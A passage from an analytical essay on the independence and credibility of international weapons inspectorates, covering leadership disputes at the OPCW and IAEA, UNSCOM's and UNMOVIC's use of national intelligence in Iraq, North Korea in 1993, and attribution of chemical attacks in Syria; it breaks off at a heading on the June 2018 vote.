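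Publishing more data might not convince the public, because few people can judge a seismogram or a chemical analysis and a hostile government can offer its own interpretation. Galbraith's *Introduction to the Symposium on New Challenges in Weapons Inspection* summarises an essay by Mallory Stewart, an American arms control specialist, on how disinformation campaigns undermined efforts to hold Syria accountable for chemical attacks. In the same collection, Åke Sellström, who led a United Nations investigation in Syria, argues that inspectors must be able to win respect in countries that see arms control as a Western project. If he is right, who the inspectors are matters even when their evidence is good.

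Governments seem to object less to secrecy that they control. Under managed access, Veland decides what to cover, and the inspectors have to work around it. But when a secretariat withholds the name of a laboratory or the source of a tip, Veland has to trust a decision it cannot examine. Russia complained about this kind of secrecy in 2014. Giving Veland a sealed portion of the sample does not solve the problem if the suspicion began with a document that the inspectors are not allowed to show.

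## Whether the head of the body matters

In a contested case, the director general usually decides whether to rely on a document that the accused state is not allowed to see. The director general also appoints the staff, passes the inspectors' findings to the governing body and speaks for the organisation in public. Veland's officials, who have no access to other countries' inspection files, can still watch the director general on television and find out which governments campaigned for the appointment.

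If states judge the whole organisation by its head, that person's nationality, independence and conduct will strongly affect whether they trust the inspectors. Sceptics answer that heads are merely blamed or praised for what the great powers want, and that anyone else in the job would face the same complaints. An accused government would attack the head in either case, so the attacks don't show which view is right. If the head matters, the state should start to treat the inspectors differently when a new head takes over and the dispute is unchanged, whereas the sceptics would expect it to carry on as before.

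### How heads get and lose the job

At the IAEA, the Board appoints the director general with the approval of the General Conference. A candidate needs two-thirds of the Board's vote, and if nobody gets it, nominations start again, the IAEA explained in 2005. When all 35 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 24, so 12 members can block a candidate. The Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that the Board prefers to choose a single person by consensus, and that by custom a candidate who falls short of two-thirds stands aside.

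At the OPCW, the director general is appointed by the Conference, where every member has a seat, on the Executive Council's recommendation. Both organisations can renew a head's four-year term, so a director general who wants another term must seek it from governments while inspecting some of them.

Neither the IAEA's Statute nor the Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, has a clause on dismissing the organization's head before the term ends, but the OPCW's members dismissed theirs in 2002.

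### José Bustani and the OPCW, 2002

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director general in May 1997. Three years later the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, for a second term that would end in May 2005. The United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign in February 2002, and in March it put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, which left it 11 votes short of the 28 it needed.

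The Conference then met in special session at the United States' request, where abstentions did not count against a motion. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani at once, 7 voted to keep him and 43 abstained, so fewer than half of the 98 participating states supported the dismissal. In 1982, Israel's opponents at the IAEA had also switched to a vote that was easier to win, and the United States had walked out in protest.

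American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. In its decision, the Conference mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in him. Bustani replied that the real motive was political and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has since said that Washington wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

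He took the OPCW to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. It also said that some members had accepted his second term only because there was no other candidate. The tribunal rejected the argument about jurisdiction in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, and held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the reasons are political.

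The tribunal argued mainly that a fixed term cannot protect a head's independence if the members can end it whenever they like. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had put a defence to "an independent and impartial body". Bustani had answered the charges, but only the governments voting on his removal had judged his answer. The tribunal set the decision aside and ordered the OPCW to pay him the salary he would have earned until May 2005, 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 in costs.

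Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within about two months of dismissing him. The judges observed that the Conference "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States, but the lack of a fair procedure was enough to decide the case. They did not rule on whether the charges were true or whether American pressure amounted to a misuse of authority. The judgment is therefore good evidence that the procedure was unfair, but not that Bustani managed the organisation well, and it cannot show what inspected states thought of him. Every later director general knew, however, that he had been dismissed less than two years after being reappointed by acclamation.

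### Mohamed ElBaradei's third term, 2005

Three years later the United States tried to replace ElBaradei, the Egyptian who had headed the IAEA since 1997, this time by waiting for his term to run out. American officials said two terms were enough for the head of any UN agency, and cited a non-binding recommendation by some UN members. His two predecessors, the Swedes Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, had served for 20 and 16 years.

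ElBaradei had also contradicted the American government about Iraq, reporting before the 2003 invasion that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American inspectors later reached the same conclusion. Some Western officials complained that he listed Iran's violations without saying that the Board should find it in non-compliance. In an interview quoted in Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*, he answered that his reports laid out the facts and that deciding what to do was a political matter for member states.

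The United States campaigned hard to replace ElBaradei. Pomper cites a December 2004 Washington Post story that American officials had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and were searching them for something to use against him. Washington also looked for a rival candidate, but Australia's foreign minister publicly declined, and two Japanese diplomats seem to have refused as well. Possible candidates from Brazil and South Korea were at a disadvantage because the IAEA was asking questions about their countries' nuclear programmes.

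The United States needed 11 other Board members to block ElBaradei. It formally announced its opposition in April 2005, apparently alone, and the Board postponed the vote until June, as JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005) reported. No other member accepted the American argument for a two-term limit. The United States dropped its opposition after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met ElBaradei on 9 June, and within a week the Board agreed by consensus to reappoint him.

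The way the dispute ended gave Iran a new reason for suspicion. In Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA*, an unnamed Western diplomat said that the United States had decided to back ElBaradei in exchange for what it hoped would be a tougher stance on Iran. Diplomats at the agency denied that he had made any deal. One anonymous remark is poor evidence of a bargain, especially since the United States was already losing the dispute and had little to offer. But an Iranian official could not rule a bargain out, and would have had less reason to suspect one if ElBaradei had not been seeking a third term.

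### Yukiya Amano and the leaked cables

In July 2009, Amano, a Japanese diplomat, narrowly won the election to succeed ElBaradei. American diplomats in Vienna saw the change as a chance to influence the agency. The subject line of their cable, reproduced in *US embassy cables* (2013), included the words "U.S. influence in the Agency". They called the change a "once-a-decade opportunity" to modernise the organisation and strengthen the new director general's office.

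A second cable, from October 2009, did more damage. According to the extract in the New Statesman, Amano had reminded the American ambassador that he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent, but that he was "solidly in the US ..." on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments. Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path* also quotes the American mission's description of him as a "DG of all states, but in agreement with us". WikiLeaks published the cables in late 2010, a year after he took office.

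American diplomats wrote the cable. They had supported Amano and had reason to tell Washington that their support had been worthwhile. A newly elected head may also tell each large contributor what it wants to hear, and nobody leaked what other embassies wrote about Amano. Still, a suspicious government would reasonably give the cable more weight than a public statement, because the diplomats did not expect Tehran to read it.

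Amano declined to comment on the cable but said his investigation of Iran was factual and objective. "Everything in my reports are facts," he told reporters, according to Solar Daily. This did not fully answer the charge, because the head of a body can favour one side by choosing which facts to report, when to report them and how much to emphasise them. In his first report on Iran, in February 2010, Amano had raised the fear that the country might be working on a nuclear warhead for a missile.

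The leak is weak evidence that a head's reputation changes how a state behaves. The cables gave Iran a better argument that Amano was biased, but Iran had accused him of bias before the leak, and by June 2010 he was already complaining that it had barred some of his inspectors.

### Rafael Grossi's candidacy, 2025–26

Amano's critics suspected him of repaying past support, while Grossi, the Argentine who has led the IAEA since 2019, was suspected of seeking support for his next job. On 25 November 2025 the presidents of the UN General Assembly and the Security Council invited nominations for the next UN secretary-general. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 2025 from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) said that candidates already working in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. Argentina nominated Grossi the next day, and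 he stayed at the IAEA.

A candidate for UN secretary-general needs at least nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The IAEA reports on matters in which all five have a stake, so a director general who runs for the post has a reason not to anger them. In PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), a former UN official gave the example of Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation. If something went wrong there and Grossi, the director general, wanted to speak out, Russia could tell him to back off, and he would have to think about its veto. The official called this concern speculative. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, told PassBlue that Grossi's ambition made it impossible for him to run the agency neutrally.

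Critics also complained that an agency head running for UN Secretary-General has an unfair advantage, because they travel at the agency's expense and regularly meet the ministers who will decide the race. Rebeca Grynspan, the Costa Rican head of the UN's trade and development agency, gave up her duties for the campaign. In PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026), she argued that conflicts of interest include access, visibility and travel, as well as actual misuse of a position.

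Grossi replied that the letter only required him to consider the matter. He wrote that he had done so "seriously" and that his responsibilities obliged him to continue. He had informed the Board, and he declared that he would pay for the campaign himself. At a public hearing in April 2026, he described the IAEA as related to the UN system but not properly part of it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi*. When a group of small and medium-sized countries asked how he would safeguard his independence, he pointed to his record in Vienna. Sam Daws, a former UN official, told PassBlue that Grossi had been "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

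Grossi was right about the wording, but that only settles whether he had a duty to step aside. He had a conflict of interest either way. His argument that the work is important is more serious, given the wars around Iranian and Ukrainian nuclear sites, though his critics answered that qualified deputies could take over. The importance of the work also makes doubts about the person in charge more harmful.

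It is less clear which way the candidacy would have pushed Grossi. Britain, France and the United States had sponsored a resolution against Iran in November 2025, while Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. He had to be acceptable to all five, so a report slanted towards either camp could have lost him the job. It was safer, and so more tempting, to say less or to say it later, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

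Iran itself objected mostly to what Grossi said. It accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack in June 2025 by saying just beforehand that he could not be sure Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). In May 2026, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman objected that the IAEA's job was verification, "not political messaging about the Strait of Hormuz", according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran Slams Grossi over 'Political' Remarks beyond IAEA Mandate* (2026).

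The Security Council held its first straw poll, an informal secret ballot, on 30 July 2026, with seven candidates. By the tenth, on 30 November, there were eight. The Council does not publish the results, so the figures below for the four leading candidates come from leaks:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
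| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

News outlets disagree about Rodrigues-Birkett's result but agree that Grossi was two votes short of the nine he needed and that three of the five permanent members opposed him. *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (Wagenheim, 2026) reports that the other two supported him. On 4 December the Council had still not recommended anyone, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), and diplomats were discussing a caretaker to take over when António Guterres's term ended on 31 December.

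If Grossi did shape his work to please the permanent members, he failed with three of them. But the leaks do not show which three, and those members may have had other reasons to oppose him, such as wanting a woman to hold the post for the first time. Two permanent members also opposed Grynspan, even though she had stepped aside.

### What four disputes can show

The American campaigns against Bustani and ElBaradei are evidence that the head of an oversight body does more than carry out what the great powers want. The United States spent months on these campaigns and lost a good deal of goodwill over them, which would have made little sense if its officials had expected any successor to act the same way.

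There is much less evidence on whether inspected states trust the head of a body than on what people believe heads do. The United States opposed heads from Brazil and Egypt, while Iran accused heads from Japan and Argentina of bias. These governments may have been reacting to the heads' nationality or to what the heads had said about Iraq or Iran, and the four cases fit both explanations equally well. They are also four of the most controversial cases, and heads who kept every government reasonably content attracted less attention.

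A better test would follow one inspected state's dealings with successive heads. Iraq dealt with Rolf Ekéus, Richard Butler and Hans Blix as chief weapons inspectors, and Iran has dealt with ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi. However, the facts of the dispute changed along with the person, so the comparison can suggest that the head matters but not how much.

### Four remedies

Choosing only heads from non-aligned states would keep the post away from the accuser's allies. But such a head may reassure Iran and worry the United States, which tried to remove the heads from Egypt, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil, an observer. The rule would also shrink the pool of candidates, which was already small in 2005, and a country's alignment can change while its citizen is in office.

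A single term would remove the need to campaign for reappointment. ElBaradei would not have needed American consent in 2005, and Iran would not have had to wonder what he had given in exchange. Ivonne Baki, one of the candidates trailing in the 2026 race, proposed a single five-year term for the secretary-general on the same grounds, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. A single term would not remove political debts from the first election, which were the problem with Amano. It may also make heads think about their next job sooner. A term of seven or eight years would reduce that problem, but a poorly chosen head would stay in office longer.

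A ban on seeking another international office while serving would address Grossi's situation most directly. A ban that began only with the nomination would come too late if, as Jiménez believes, Grossi had been planning his candidacy since early 2024. Members could add a waiting period of, say, two years after the head leaves, so that nobody in the post could expect an early reward. This would deter some able people from applying. Temporary leave is milder, but the acting head would know that the permanent head might return within months. Grossi's term at the IAEA runs until December 2027, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Chief Grossi Voices Interest in UN Leadership*. If he loses the race and completes his term, he will spend another year reporting on matters that concern the governments that opposed him.

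Allowing removal only for cause would make the tribunal's reasoning in Bustani's case a written rule. The members would define misconduct in advance, and an independent panel would hear the charges before any vote. The usual objection is that a director general also has a political role, and governments may have good reason to replace one who is honest but ineffective, but with four-year terms they would seldom have to wait long. Of the four remedies, this one seems to have the fewest drawbacks. It would have forced the United States to prove its charges in 2002, though the United States could still have withheld its dues.

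## Whether inspectors can use national intelligence: Iraq and North Korea

Even a director general whom every government respects has few ways to find a site a state has hidden. Inspectors have no spy satellites or secret agents of their own, but some member governments have both. Inspectors who accept intelligence from these governments are more likely to find the site, but the state can then say that the inspectors work for its enemies.

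Suppose Veland has hidden a centrifuge hall in one of 10,000 buildings large enough to hold it. Inspectors searching six buildings a day would need more than four and a half years to check them all, and Veland could move the machines in the meantime. If a rival's satellite photographs new power lines at three of the buildings and the rival passes on the addresses, the inspectors can visit all three in one morning. But the rival might add a fourth address, a missile base that it has long wanted to see inside. Veland can't tell whether a visit is based on evidence of a centrifuge hall or on the rival's wish to spy, and the inspectors may not know either.

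Iraq is the best-documented case, because two United Nations inspectorates worked there one after the other, under different rules on intelligence.

### Inspectors on loan

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, which its own safeguards had missed. Sanctions on Iraqi oil were to last until Iraq had disarmed, which gave Iraq reason both to cooperate and to hide well whatever it meant to keep.

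Many people expected the job to take about a year, and UNSCOM began without a regular budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, compiled by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, governments lent and paid almost all the inspectors and headquarters staff. UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, was on loan from Britain. He recalled in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* with Krasno (2001) that Germany provided helicopters, the United States provided laboratory equipment, and the first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, spent much of his time raising money. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of Iraq's permitted oil sales, or about 16 million dollars every six months on sales of 2 billion, but governments continued to supply the inspectors.

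In June 1991, American satellite images helped lead inspectors to a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards fired warning shots while the inspectors took photographs.

By 1998 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Iraq had declared much of this material. The biological weapons programme was harder to find because until 1995 Iraq denied that it existed. Inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not explain where the medium had gone.

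### Two eavesdropping operations

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. UNSCOM realised that the security services hiding Iraq's weapons documents were largely the same ones that protected Saddam. Anyone who studied how Iraq hid its weapons would therefore also learn how Saddam was protected, which mattered because the United States wanted him removed from power.

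In 1996 Ekéus let inspectors carry radio scanners into Iraq and record these services' radio traffic. The inspectors sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding, according to a January 1999 Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. The results came back too late to catch anyone moving documents, but they helped UNSCOM understand the methods of concealment. In March 1998, under Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler, the United States took over the operation with automatic equipment and gave transcripts only to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM had no way to check.

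The United States also hid an operation from UNSCOM's chairmen. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's surveillance cameras as cover. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, relay stations transmitted the cameras' pictures to Baghdad by radio. Technicians on loan from the United States, who worked for its intelligence services, built the stations and hid antennas in them to pick up the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, which were unrelated to banned weapons and of no use to UNSCOM.

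Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Ekéus doubted them at first. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier denials. In 2002, BBC News reported, Ekéus himself accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections. He said they had tried to find out where Saddam was.

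UNSCOM's scanner operation and the hidden antennas call for different precautions. An inspectorate can avoid repeating the scanner operation by refusing to collect anything that a government will keep for its own purposes. That rule would not have stopped the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM did not know about them. UNSCOM would have needed its own equipment and technicians to prevent them.

The scanners helped inspectors a little and the antennas didn't help them at all, but these two operations did more than the satellite images or the U-2 to make UNSCOM look like a front for spies.

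### Ekéus, Butler and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq got on better with Ekéus than with Butler, an Australian diplomat who succeeded him in mid-1997. Ekéus kept some distance from Washington. He told Gellman that American team leaders reported directly to their own government in 1991 until he stopped them. In 1996 he and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, agreed on rules for entering sites that Iraq considered sensitive. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that the United States and some of its allies saw these rules as a concession.

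Butler was blunter in public, and he agreed to let Washington decide which intercepts he could read. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) draws on his time as a British member of UNSCOM's advisory commission to warn that inspectors lose political support when they adopt a "hectoring tone". He concedes that other leaders might have managed UNSCOM's final period better.

But Butler had a harder job than Ekéus. Ekéus had already approved the scanners and begun searching the security services' buildings, which led to some of the worst confrontations. In March 1997, before Butler arrived, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had given up its banned weapons. According to Responsible Statecraft (2023), Ekéus took this speech as confirmation that her task was to keep the sanctions in place. If Iraq could gain nothing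 by disarming, even a tactful chairman had little to offer it. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring. The change of chairman may have made relations worse, but they would probably have worsened under Ekéus too.

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. In December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his staff. He withdrew them for their safety, and American and British aircraft then began bombing Iraq. FAIR, an American media watchdog, has criticised newspapers for later misreporting the order of these events.

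The first detailed press reports of American eavesdropping appeared on 6 January 1999, months after Iraq had ended inspections, so they cannot explain that decision. Iraq had long suspected spying and had banned American inspectors for a time, but it had also obstructed UNSCOM since 1991, when it had weapons to hide. The reports did UNSCOM more harm among other governments. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports included the claim that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose its bombing targets. Butler, already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and the Council replaced UNSCOM in December.

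UNSCOM rid Iraq of most of its banned weapons but lost the trust of several governments while doing so. Iraq's accusation of spying was partly true, which is some evidence against the sceptical view that states complain only about results, although Iraq would have complained about UNSCOM even without the spying.

### The Amorim panel's reforms

In January 1999 the Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to lead a panel on how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and three from the IAEA, so most had worked in the system they were proposing to reform.

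The panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and limit its use of staff paid by governments. It said intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, though inspectors could discuss a tip with its provider to clarify it. The panel also wanted the inspectorate to keep its public comments to facts and leave political judgements to the Security Council. It recommended that a group of commissioners oversee the inspectorate's work, and this group could hear Iraq's complaints about inspectors' behaviour.

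The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, suggested that the panel hoped to please both camps in the Council. Britain and the United States would get intrusive inspections, and China, France and Russia would get an end to UNSCOM. The panel knew that Iraq might still refuse, and concluded that no system could work on the ground without Iraqi acceptance and that how to obtain it was "the fundamental question" for the Council. The British Iraq Inquiry later quoted this passage.

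In December 1999 the Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France and Russia abstaining. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its chairman in 2000. UNMOVIC's own comparison with UNSCOM shows how far it applied the panel's advice:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | Their own governments | The UN, mostly on short-term contracts |
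| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, and on the job for others | Several weeks for every inspector |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Sample analysis | Outside teams | Its own screening laboratory and a network of others |
| Commissioners | Met twice a year, and some joined inspections | Met every three months to review reports and policy |

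UNMOVIC drew its reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries, but kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Experts in mass-producing nerve agent or anthrax, like centrifuge engineers, come from only a handful of states. A UN contract changed who paid these experts but could not prevent an intelligence service from secretly recruiting one.

The 16 commissioners also served as individuals, but some still voiced their governments' concerns. UNMOVIC found this useful because the Council's permanent members could comment on inspections before a dispute reached the Council. The Washington Institute thought the new design gave the Council a larger role in managing inspections and made UNMOVIC less independent than UNSCOM had been. The reforms distanced the inspectors from individual governments but tied them more closely to the Council as a whole.

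Mathews (2004), in *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*, argued for replacing the one-way rule with regular two-way communication, with protection against misuse by either side. If inspectors find only chicken sheds at an address, the agency that supplied it should know that its source is unreliable before it sends ten more tips from the same person. This is sensible, but feedback also lets a government use inspectors to answer its own questions. An inspectorate could tell the provider that a tip was wrong without describing everything else its staff saw at the site.

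### Blix's inspectors in Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, although UNMOVIC had already adopted most of the panel's reforms. Iraq relented in the autumn of 2002, as American forces gathered in the Gulf and the Security Council unanimously threatened serious consequences. Reuters (2002) recorded Ekéus saying in an interview that without pressure on Iraq one could "forget it".

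Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Findlay writes that Iraq did not keep inspectors out of any site. It did delay surveillance flights and obstruct interviews with scientists unless Iraqi officials were present. Blix judged Iraq's cooperation good on process, meaning access, but not on substance. He listed about 100 unanswered questions, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX.

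The reforms may have made it easier for Iraq to cooperate once inspectors had arrived, for example because the inspectors had learned about Iraqi culture and fewer of them were paid by foreign governments. But Iraq also knew that turning them away could start a war, and nobody can separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of that threat. Iraq's earlier refusal shows that the reforms were not enough on their own.

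Iraqi leaders kept accusing the inspectors. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein said that they were doing intelligence work, citing their questions about scientists and ordinary army camps. He had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it. UNMOVIC claims that its wide mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda, but Saddam's remarks suggest that the mix did not prevent him from making such accusations.

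American officials called the inspections a "sham", according to Mathews, and criticised Blix for not taking scientists and their families abroad for interviews. At the same time, Findlay writes, the United States failed to give UNMOVIC timely and reliable intelligence. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that tips from governments had helped his inspectors find anything in only three cases, and never weapons of mass destruction.

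Blix also found it difficult to keep to facts. In January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and supporters of an invasion repeated his judgement. In February he questioned the American interpretation of satellite images that supposedly showed Iraq moving chemical munitions, and opponents of the war repeated his doubts. In a crisis, governments on both sides will use even a careful assessment as an argument. Only listing the missing anthrax would have been more strictly factual, but the Council also needed to know whether Iraq was likely to answer the questions about it.

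UNMOVIC left shortly before the invasion. It had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, only a few empty chemical shells and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which it was destroying. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for more than a year. Its final report, written mainly by UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

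Findlay's claim that UNMOVIC verified that Iraq had essentially disarmed is a little generous, since Blix still had 100 open questions and never told the Council that the weapons were gone. He accurately reported that his inspectors had found none and could not account for some old stocks. His report was closer to the truth than the intelligence services' assessments, but it did not stop the war.

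UNSCOM and UNMOVIC also had different supporters. In 1999 the United States defended UNSCOM while Russia and France attacked it. In 2003 Russia and France wanted UNMOVIC to continue inspecting, and both later favoured keeping some of its skills at the UN, while the United States wanted to close it. Each government found one inspectorate more convenient than the other, as the sceptical explanation predicts. But the United States had no evidence against UNMOVIC comparable to the hidden antennas.

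The use of UNSCOM for spying may also have made it harder for Iraq to prove its innocence. Iraq delayed letting UNMOVIC fly the American U-2 spy plane, and Washington treated the delay as a sign of guilt. But after the 1998 bombing, even an Iraqi officer with no weapons to hide could fear what an American plane might photograph. Saddam also had other reasons not to cooperate, such as keeping Iran unsure about his weapons, so the earlier spying can explain only part of the delay.

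### Satellite images of North Korea, 1993

Ten years earlier, as head of the IAEA, Blix had used American intelligence against North Korea and openly told the Board so. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the agency fully verify its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990.

The agency's inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site and dated them. Plutonium-241, one of the forms of plutonium in used reactor fuel, gradually turns into americium, about 5 per cent of it in the first year and about 14 per cent in three years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to purification in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it admitted.

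The inspectors could have learned more from the waste. American satellite images appeared to show that North Korea had disguised two waste stores near the plant. North Korea said they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, the first the agency had demanded from an unwilling state, and North Korea refused. On 22 February, in a closed session, the agency showed the images to the Board. Three days later the Board called on North Korea, without a vote, to admit the inspectors.

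North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. It accused the agency of partiality and objected to its use of intelligence from the United States, with which it had signed only an armistice after the Korean War. It also blamed a large military exercise by the United States and South Korea. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but the agency never carried out its special inspection.

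The images do not fully explain this. North Korea had refused access before the Board saw them, and if the waste would have exposed North Korea, it would have objected to any evidence that led inspectors to the waste. Its accusation of American control was also weaker than Iraq's, because the suspicion came from the agency's own samples, the United States supplied the images openly, and nobody has shown that inspectors collected anything for the United States in return.

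The Board's reaction is better evidence about trust than North Korea's. Governments that might have refused to act on an American tip could examine the images and compare them with the samples. China let the February request pass but opposed the referral in April, perhaps because it expected the Security Council to make matters worse.

In 1993 most of the Board had to trust that the United States had not altered the satellite pictures or withheld others. By 2003 UNMOVIC could buy commercial images that showed details 60 centimetres across, and a suspicious government could order its own. Secret documents and intercepted conversations remain much harder to check, and the agency's later questions about Iran's past weapons work relied partly on documents from other governments.

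## Whether inspectors can assign blame: chemical weapons in Syria

In Iraq and North Korea, inspectors had to work out whether a government was hiding something. In Syria, they had evidence from victims, craters and gas cylinders, and could often show that someone had used a chemical weapon. Governments disagreed about whether the inspectors should also say who had used it, which diplomats call attribution.

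One side holds that a technical body should establish what happened and let states decide who is guilty. A laboratory can find traces of chlorine gas in a piece of wood, but linking the gas to an air force takes flight records, witnesses and sometimes intelligence, which other governments can't easily check. Inspectors also need access from the government they may end up accusing. The other side answers that an organisation isn't neutral if it knows who dropped the gas and keeps quiet, because its silence helps the culprit. Ahmet Üzümcü, the Turkish diplomat who headed the OPCW until July 2018, called the lack of attribution a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

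### From reporting use to naming users

In March 2013, after Syria's government and other states requested it, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon ordered the first investigation. The investigators were asked to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. That August, the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in a Damascus suburb, according to a US government count that Stewart cites in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*. The investigators confirmed that sarin had been used but did not say who had used it.

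Under threat of American air strikes, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy under the OPCW's supervision. The OPCW's reputation was probably never higher. *The OPCW and Syria*, a commentary from that period by the British think tank BASIC, contrasted the OPCW with the IAEA and praised the OPCW for being credible and being seen as credible.

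But the attacks continued, mostly with chlorine. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could also report that chemical weapons had been used but not say who had used them. That September it reported that witnesses "invariably" connected the weapons to helicopters overhead. As Stewart points out, only the government had helicopters. The mission had kept to its mandate, but any reader could work out that it meant the government.

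In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism found that government forces had dropped chlorine in three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard twice, which is some evidence that it was not simply building a case against the government. But it had no permanent staff, and each of its two one-year mandates probably produced only about six months of effective investigation. Some investigators also refused to consider other explanations because they thought the culprit was obvious.

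Russia, Syria's ally, voted to create the mechanism in 2015 but vetoed its renewal three times in October and November 2017. The first veto came two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia criticised the investigators' methods, including their failure to visit the town. Further vetoes stopped the Council from creating a replacement. Russia can't have opposed every form of attribution, since it had voted for the mechanism. It accepted investigators who depended on a Council where it had a veto, and withdrew its support once they had blamed its ally.

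### The vote of June 2018

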